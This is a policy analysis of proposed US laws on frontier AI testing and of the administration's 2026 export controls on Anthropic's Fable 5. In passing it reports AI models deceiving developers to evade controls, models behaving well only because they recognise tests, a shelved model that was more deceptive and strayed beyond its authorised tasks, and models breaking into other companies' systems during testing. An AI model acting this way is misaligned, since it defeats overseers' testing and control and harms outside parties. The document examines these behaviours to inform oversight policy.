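Government testers acknowledge the limits of their work. When the US and UK institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also says it does not aim to certify any system as safe. A law that treats passing such a body's tests as proof of safety would go beyond what the testers claim.

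S. 2938 calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible but does not define the term, which could mean only that the tester does not know which company made the model. If the sponsors also want tests that the model cannot recognize as tests, they should add that requirement. One method is to rerun real tasks, with customers' names removed, so that the test looks like ordinary work. The tester would need records that only the developer has.

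Another remedy is to monitor models after release. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, partly provides for this. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it occurs in a test designed to bring it out. This exclusion saves companies from reporting every result of such tests, but the Commerce Department may not learn of the most worrying ones until the next audit or risk summary. Sending those results to the department confidentially would be a modest extra burden.

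### A test that stopped a release

Tests can still be good enough to act on. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

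The case shows why a bad result is usually more informative than a good one. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Deception that appears anyway is much harder to dismiss. Some failures are still false alarms, because a badly designed test can confuse a model or cause behavior that would never occur in practice. But a tester can rerun a failed test and look for such flaws, and has nothing to investigate if the danger never appeared.

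A law can let officials act when a model fails a test, even if no one yet knows how to certify that a model is safe. Passing would mean only that the tests had found no reason to stop the release.

The case is weaker evidence for leaving the decision to companies, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and could have lowered it. A competitor with the same results might have released its model, and no federal statute would have stopped it.

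A company could do something similar under FRONTIER's July text. Large developers set their own risk thresholds in a published safety framework, and must publish a justification within 30 days of significantly changing it. A developer whose model failed on February 28 could loosen its threshold on March 1, release the model on March 2 and explain the change on March 31.

Medical researchers routinely guard against this by registering a trial's main measure before it starts, so that they cannot pick a more flattering one afterward. Hong and colleagues did the same, and also registered their analysis plan before they learned which participants had used AI. Congress could require a developer to file its tests and pass marks with the Commerce Department before the final tests begin. The developer could still change them for a good reason, but the changes would not apply to a model that had just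 failed.

### How the proposals allow for better tests

The table shows the deadlines that would follow if each proposal became law on July 1, 2027.

| Proposal | What comes first | What comes later | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Testing program by September 29, 2027 | Plan for permanent rules by June 25, 2028 | Department updates the plan yearly; Congress has to act on it; program ends July 1, 2034 |
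| FRONTIER, July text | Rules for safety frameworks and IVOs by December 28, 2027 | Large developers' frameworks by July 1, 2028 | Department reviews framework rules yearly; IVOs keep methods current |
| SAFE | Emergency orders almost at once | Most other duties on January 1, 2029 | Sponsors want rules that adapt to the technology |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Definition of the top tier by July 1, 2028 | Deployment rules for that tier by January 1, 2030 | Agency revises its own rules |

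S. 2938 would have the Energy Department collect test data first, then send Congress a plan. The plan would have to describe the trends its tests have found, including any signs that models can copy themselves, deceive people or automate AI research, and propose rules that stay useful as algorithms improve.

The first plan would rest on very little evidence. If companies release 20 models a year, the department would see about 15 between the opening of the program and the deadline. Even if it missed no dangerous ability in any of them, by the same arithmetic as before, its tests could still be missing something in 18% of models. After seven years and about 135 models, that figure would fall to about 2%, so the yearly updates are likely to be more valuable than the first plan. But the department can count its misses only if it hears about problems after release, and the bill doesn't require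 anyone to report incidents.

A drawback of the seven-year limit is that the program and the duty to take part in it end if Congress does nothing in 2034, so opponents would only have to block a renewal. Under the three-year limit on preemption in the Great American AI Act, by contrast, companies that wanted one national rule would have had to go back to Congress to keep it.

Putting an expiry date on individual tests would make more sense. A required test could lapse after two years unless the agency showed that the test still detected what it was meant to. The duty to give testers access would continue, and companies would not keep paying for tests that every model passes.

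SAFE delays its main duties by 18 months, a little longer than the time since the biology trial ended in August 2025. Tests designed at the start of a delay that long may be out of date by the end.

The wait also leaves a gap. The emergency powers start almost at once, but an official can halt a dangerous model only after learning that it is dangerous, and most of the duties that would produce that information take effect later. If government testers had access to models from the start, they could try out the tests during the wait and drop those that did not work before any pass mark applied. Representative Beyer, a sponsor, wants Congress to move "swiftly" and to get the law right, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, and trying out the tests early would help with both.

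Emergency powers are also useful after standards are in place, because the standards may not cover a new kind of danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep a residual authority to address an imminent threat that "outruns the standards in force", subject to prompt court review.

FRONTIER's rule that an IVO loses its license when its methods become obsolete works if one organization falls behind the others, but not if they all fall behind together, which is likely when a new model learns to recognize a common type of test. Suppose all three licensed organizations use similar tests for deception, and the next generation of models can recognize them. Read strictly, the bill would require the under secretary to revoke all three licenses, leaving nobody to examine the largest developers.

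A better rule would apply to the testing method without affecting the license. The under secretary could declare a test unreliable and give every organization 90 days to replace it. Any report in the meantime would be marked incomplete. The bill should also define when a test is obsolete. Signs could include models that recognize the test, scores too high to distinguish one model from another, and incidents that the test should have predicted.

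FRONTIER also requires the Commerce Department to review its rules for safety frameworks every year, and developers to review their frameworks at least as often. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, but an important discovery made just after one review might not be considered until the next, almost a year later. Congress could require an extra review after any serious incident that the tests missed.

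**Leaving it to an agency.** The two model acts give most of these decisions to a new agency. This avoids writing a bad test into law, but the agency still has to find reliable ones. The 2024 act's 80% benchmark trigger, for example, would no longer identify the dangerous models once every new model scored that high, as the best ones did on Kelly and colleagues' exam. The agency would have to keep finding harder tests, and the act's long deadlines for its other rules suggest that the agency could be slow.

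Americans for Responsible Innovation would phase in both the rules and the private assessors. It notes that no market for independent assurance exists yet, and would have the government do the assessments until private firms were ready.

### The argument over waiting

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

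People who want lawmakers to wait can point to the biology trial. Before it began, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, against 12% without it. In the trial, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it did so. Congress could easily have used that forecast in 2025 to set a strict standard, which would have restricted models that made little measurable difference.

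Bad tests can also do harm once a law requires them. Companies will train their models to pass them, which makes the scores less informative. A passing score can reassure customers and officials who should still be careful. And the requirement is hard to repeal once firms have built businesses on the testing.

If legislators wait for reliable tests, nobody can say when they should stop waiting. Models keep changing while researchers study them, as they did during the biology trial, so by the time researchers settle on a method, it may work for models nobody uses anymore. More capable models will probably also be better at recognizing tests, so the tests could become less reliable even if the researchers improve.

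Schiff argues from experience with social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. He wrote in September that Congress "cannot fail here". The comparison suggests that companies' own rules will not necessarily make up for a lack of legislation, though it does not show that any particular test works. The Institute for Law & AI, in a commentary on the June draft of the Great American AI Act, also wanted legislation as soon as possible. According to the institute, Trahan said she had decided to support that bill because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. No statute yet required a company to provide the information that changed her mind.

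The two sides are partly arguing about different laws. How reliable a test must be depends on what happens to a model that fails it. Suppose companies release 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, and a mediocre test catches 60% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 1.2 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones a year. As in the earlier example, assume that releasing a dangerous model causes a net loss of $6 billion and that blocking a harmless one for a year causes a loss of $3.9 billion.

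| What happens to a flagged model | Loss avoided | Cost for harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked for a year | $7.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Delayed six months for a better test | $7.2 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Delayed 60 days for a better test | $7.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

The test is clearly worth having if a failure means a delay, but barely so if it means a year's ban. This assumes the better test gives the right answer. Sixty days may be enough to test for hacking or deception, because testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. It is probably too short for laboratory biology, unless the government keeps a laboratory and volunteers ready.

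In the same example, an average of 0.8 dangerous models a year would pass the test, so a company should not be able to drop its other precautions because its model passed. Congress could bar developers from advertising a pass as government approval of the model's safety, and could make clear that passing is no defense against a lawsuit.

On these assumptions, there is a strong case for waiting to pass a law that permanently bans a model based on one uncertain score. The case for waiting is much weaker if the law requires access, reports and short delays, because officials can easily undo those measures if the tests turn out to be wrong, though a company will have lost some sales.

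### Access as a way to improve the tests

Some supporters of mandatory testing think the law should come first. They expect good tests to follow once a law gives evaluators access to models, because evaluators learn what works by trying their methods on many systems and comparing the results with what happens later. MIRI supports S. 2938 largely for this reason, describing it as a bill that "creates understanding today so that we can take action tomorrow". MIRI also wanted companies to disclose information before training or internal use, whereas under the current text the Energy Department would have to know to ask for it.

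The biology trial needed access to models without their safety filters, since a filter that blocked answers would have hidden how much the model could help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the study, so companies can support good research without a law. But the trial covered three companies that volunteered. A developer whose model would look bad has the strongest reason to stay out, so results from volunteers may make the industry look safer than it is.

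A law could also give testers access that voluntary agreements rarely guarantee. They could test several versions of a model from the same training run to see when a dangerous ability appeared. They could study failed models that never reached the market, which are especially useful for checking whether a test can detect danger. They could also compare their predictions with incident reports from every developer. The government would contribute knowledge that companies lack. OpenAI argues that no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence, weapons expertise or secure computing.

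Access does not guarantee better tests, though. An agency could collect model weights for seven years and learn very little if it had too few scientists or never checked its predictions. Secrecy makes this more likely, because outsiders cannot point out mistakes in a test they have never seen.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the classified cyber tests that the government set up in 2026 because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money.

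S. 2938 also calls for independent assessments, but only where feasible, and they would be classified. Congress could add a requirement to publish each test's error rate and, once the test is retired, its questions. The most dangerous biology and weapons questions would have to stay secret, but publishing the rest would let university researchers find flaws that the agency had missed. Models might learn the published answers, but that would do little harm because the test would no longer be in use.

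## Release controls the US executive imposed without a statute in 2026

An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 created the classified cyber tests that the Federation of American Scientists criticized. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an export law to force Anthropic's newest public model, Fable 5, off the market. Officials then asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, wrote a testing framework that they would not publish, and got six companies to promise to hire safety auditors. Congress had not passed a law on any of these measures.

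| Step | Legal authority | Trigger and evidence | Time taken | Company's recourse | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | President's control of federal agencies | Models' growing hacking ability | 60 days to design the tests | Decline to take part | None directly |
| June 12 letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Report of a way around Fable's safeguards | Withdrawn after 18 days | Apply for a license, negotiate, or sue on narrow grounds | Both models went offline worldwide |
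| June 26 limits on GPT-5.6 | None made public; a request | Concern about cyber misuse | 13 days | Refuse, and risk a letter | Only approved customers had access |
| August framework | June 2 order | Model passes a classified threshold | Up to 30 days | Decline to take part | Possible delay |
| September accord and December deadlines | None; a voluntary agreement | Not tied to one model | Deadlines of December 31 and January 31 | Miss the deadline without penalty | None so far |

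### The June order

Some officials had publicly compared the oversight they wanted to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The lobbying firm BGR wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump was due to sign a stronger draft of the executive order on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The draft asked developers to give the government their models up to 90 days before release, and the final order cut the maximum to 30 days, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

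The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals only with cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark and threshold. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access.

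By its own terms, Section 3 of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. This limit is weaker than it seems because a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order. A drafter who wants to prevent licensing would also have to forbid it under other statutes. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company could not use it to sue over a leaked model or a review that ran past 30 days.

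### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was released to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cyber defenders. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved its release.

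At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license to export either model or make it available to any "foreign person" wherever located, as quoted in Newstimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

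A report by Amazon researchers triggered the directive. They had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

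Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

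Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. The Kimi result weakens that argument as far as the Amazon findings go, because Chinese users already had a model that could do the same thing. A better argument for acting is that someone who finds one bypass three days after release may soon find a worse one. That could justify a short pause while officials checked, but it is harder to see how it justified a worldwide ban on 90 minutes' notice.

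Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House. Kessler also said the letter did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

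Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On June 26 a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable stayed offline. Meanwhile the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

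Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Kessler had named CAISI as the office that assesses these risks. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when Lutnick sent the letter, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

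### An export that may not be an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export license. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one unprecedented in its breadth. The letter cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on exports to foreign military intelligence.

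In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown doubted both legal grounds for the letter. The department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the technology or source code. A bill now in Congress would let the department control remote access, which suggests that it did not already have the power. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter covered Canadian civilians as well as Russian military officers.

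Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the letter's legal basis is novel and uncertain. The essay considers the government's most plausible reply, that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology because a foreign lab could train its own model on Fable's answers (distillation). But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though programmers can work backward from them to something like the source code.

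No court had settled the question before the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew the letter. Anthropic could have sued too, but the export law exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual court review, leaving mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers. The company could also have applied for a license, though nobody had published the conditions for getting one.

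Export control is also a poor tool for a safety problem because it sorts users by nationality. A British nurse would have needed a license to use Fable, even though an American criminal would not. The letter led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not verify its users' citizenship. Otherwise, the model would have stayed available to most Americans, whatever they planned to do with it.

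### A request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company had shown officials the model's abilities in advance and, at their request, opened it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that only customers approved by the administration could use it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration approved customers case by case and that the criteria were unclear. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to find the threats before hostile governments could use the model.

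OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. The general release came on July 9, after 13 days (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

This was closer to an approval requirement than the Fable letter, because each customer needed the government's consent before using the model. It was also harder to challenge, because it was a request rather than an order that a judge could set aside, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that disagreed with officials. CNBC reported in July that the administration was choosing which organizations got new frontier models first, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the White House does not approve private companies'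 releases. Yet Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick, who had written that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but declined to publish it. The June order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials briefed selected companies on August 4.

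Most public information about the framework comes from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. A company submits a nearly finished model for a review of up to 30 days. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the company's own employees have limited access.

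That last condition goes further than most of the bills because it restricts internal use, which could be expensive for a company whose engineers planned to work with the new model. Under the June order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. A model that took the full 30 days and then had a partner stage as long as GPT-5.6's 13 days would reach the public after 43 days. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act allowed 60 days for a deployment permit, but applicants would have known the rules.

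Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, although nobody can recall them after publication. Some open-weight developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Companies that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train its model on them if they were public. The government could still publish which abilities it tests and what level of each it considers too high.

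### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is responsible for implementing the accord. The task force began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

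The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force's leaders and company executives set deadlines for four of its goals. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and companies face no penalties for missing a date, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

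This is much faster than FRONTIER's timetable for outside assessors. Oddly, though, the auditors are due a month before the companies have to finish the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the companies and the government had also not fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor. An auditor hired on December 31 might therefore have to start by agreeing with its client on what to audit.

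Clayton may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have one, but federal law requires most of them to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave the organization.

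### What approval a developer needs in December 2026

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing regime would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but it overstates what the law now requires. No federal statute or published rule requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model in the United States. The June order disclaims any such requirement, and both the framework and the accord are voluntary.

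A developer could still receive another letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the voluntary process. In the terms used for the bills, this is a participation requirement. Officials enforce it with an informal threat, backed by a stop power of doubtful legality. Unlike under MONITOR, a company that hears nothing from officials can release its model, though its lawyers might advise against it.

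The difference is largest for companies outside the small group that officials talk to. A startup with a strong open model may never have seen the framework and could publish the weights at any time. The export rules might not help officials after publication, because they exempt software that is already widely available.

### What a statute would have changed

The emergency power in FRONTIER's July text covers much the same situation as the June 12 letter, so it shows what a law might have changed. A few flaws that a much weaker model could also find would fall far short of the bill's catastrophe threshold. With the usual notice, Anthropic could have trained its new classifier while Fable stayed online, and it would have seen the evidence behind the order at a hearing.

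A deadline might not have ended the ban any sooner. A provisional order issued on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, two and a half times as long as the actual ban. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, the decision might not have come until July 12. For a model that millions of people already use, Congress could limit the first order to ten days and require CAISI to check within three days whether other available models can do the same thing.

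Prior approval might not have protected Fable either. If the government did approve its release, as Reuters' source claimed, the approval lasted three days. A license under MONITOR would be of little use to a company if an official could cancel it as easily. The law could limit this by allowing officials to stop an approved model only if they had evidence that they lacked when they approved it. Under that rule, officials could still have acted on the Amazon report, which was new evidence, but they would have had to explain why it mattered.

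That explanation needs a scale for how serious a bypass is, and no bill contains one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Companies should not write the scale the government uses to judge them, but CAISI could start from their draft.

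Other problems would have remained under almost any statute. Anthropic and the administration were already in a bitter dispute because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The public record does not show that this dispute caused the letter, but the possibility made the government's reasons harder to trust. A statute cannot control officials' motives, but one that required written findings would at least let a judge compare how the government treated two companies with similar models.

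Formal powers also do not stop informal requests like the one to OpenAI. A company that wants government contracts may agree to almost anything a senior official asks for in a phone call. Congress could require agencies to record each request to delay or limit a release and report it to the relevant committees within a week.

The executive's measures also left a gap that some of the bills would fill. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during testing. A rule on secure test environments might have prevented those incidents, but the export letter and a review that begins 30 days before release would not have.

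### Two conclusions from the same facts

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the Fable decision a "de facto licensing regime". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that the episode is a strong reason to legislate even if the restriction was justified. The government was apparently caught by surprise. It improvised with powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and it gave the company no due process. Without a new law, Bullock expects national security agencies to keep deciding case by case. He also thinks that an agency needs years to build the expertise for this work, so Congress cannot wait until a dangerous model appears.

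Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used nearly the same words in August when he attacked the administration's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. For opponents of licensing, the lesson is that officials used a vague power within three days of a release, on thin evidence, against a company they were already fighting, and that a clearer power would make the next ban easier to defend in court. Legion LegalTech could argue that the Fable letter was unlawful because Congress had not authorized it.

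This objection is serious, and it is a strong argument against a bill that lets an official block any model that "seems" dangerous. But voting down a bill would leave in place the power Lutnick used, and an uncertain lawsuit is weak protection for a company that has 90 minutes to comply. Even Anthropic, on the night it lost its best product, repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory process.

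A new law will protect companies only if it also stops officials from bypassing it through export controls. FRONTIER's clause on this would probably not have stopped Lutnick's letter, which relied on the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence, not on catastrophic risk. Congress would have to add either that letting people use a model over the internet is not an export, or that any order cutting off access to a released model must follow the new procedure, whatever reason officials give.

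## How the proposals were received

In 2026, Congress passed none of the bills that could have replaced the administration's improvised controls with a statute. Most stopped in a committee, and some never reached one.

### What a bill has to get through

A bill introduced in the House or Senate goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether the members vote on it. If the committee approves the bill, it needs floor time, which the Speaker controls in the House and the majority leader in the Senate. A simple majority is enough in the House, but the Senate requires 60 of its 100 votes for most legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

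No member of Congress introduced either of the Center for AI Policy's two acts. S. 2938 did not advance beyond the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegiScan lists the July FRONTIER Act as pending in House Energy and Commerce. The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill stalled before its sponsors published a text. SAFE is still a discussion draft.

Bills approved in committee may not get a floor vote. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

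The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, one month after Schiff introduced MONITOR. Realistically, he and the other sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

Sponsors sometimes avoid the wait for floor time by attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization. Opponents of state AI laws tried this in late 2025. Supporters of mandatory testing could try it too, but they would still need the consent of party leaders, who usually decide what goes into such a bill.

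### Two years without a vote

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act had no sponsor in Congress, and the center closed in 2025. In an appeal for funds earlier that year, Green-Lowe wrote that the center had failed to get money from its traditional donors and would have to close within 30 days without new funding. He warned that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. The center's own mistakes, including some in hiring, contributed to the closure, as did donors' preference for research over advocacy.

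The closure is weak evidence about the merits of licensing, because an advocacy group can run out of money however good its bill is. But the closure left the most detailed licensing statute without the people who knew it best, a year before Congress became much more interested in the subject.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. Blumenthal said it would put a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. The White House was warning at the time that regulation could slow innovation and help China. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that two of Hawley's AI bills would set back American AI and the economy. The committee did not act on S. 2938 for almost a year.

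The Great American AI Act met opposition within hours of its release on June 4, 2026, mainly because it would have displaced state laws for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. His group was already running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought its safeguards were too weak to justify overriding the states.

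Ten days later, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". People on both the left and the right disliked the preemption clause, so a sponsor could not simply win over one side by overriding the other's objections.

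Trahan and Obernolte quickly revised the draft, winning over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the June text but praised the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions, according to an announcement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, had also criticized the draft but supported the July bill. Trahan thanked the group for its "rigorous, good-faith feedback" and said Congress had to act before the next major incident.

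### The warnings of September 2026

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. In July, more than 1,300 AI company employees had asked for help pacing AI development, but Congress responded faster to the September warnings. Within about a week, Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts and new campaigns for old bills.

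Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on S. 2938, citing recent hacks by groups of AI agents and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, which he welcomed, and that he wanted "a little more process around it." This was a modest pitch to Republicans, since it presented mandatory testing as a more formal version of what President Trump was already doing.

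Lieu promoted his kill switch bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. He also privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Trahan appeared at a Washington event that also featured Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. She said FRONTIER should "just be the start" and that its Commerce Department office would work in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus."

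The Republicans who scheduled votes were much less eager. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police" and rejected a moratorium because the United States would "lose our edge to China". He also signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. In the Senate, Thune kept working with Klobuchar on a bill that built on one they had got through committee in the previous Congress, but John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, did not expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's weekly policy lunch barely touched on AI regulation.

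Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His administration had forced Fable 5 offline three months earlier, so he accepted some government control of AI. His post suggests that he objected to Congress telling him how to use that control. FRONTIER would place fairly light duties on companies, but he might still be reluctant to sign it because it would limit the executive's emergency powers.

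Some Republicans disagreed with the president. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to organize something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to regulate itself, and thought Congress could then write some of the results into law. The accord that six companies signed two weeks later roughly followed the first half of that plan.

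### The election and the bills that followed

Trump softened his tone in the autumn. Reuters reported in early November that he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". By then his task force was working on outside audits of the leading companies. He could conceivably sign a law requiring audits. He looks much less likely to sign an approval requirement, unless its sponsors could persuade him that it confirmed powers he already claimed.

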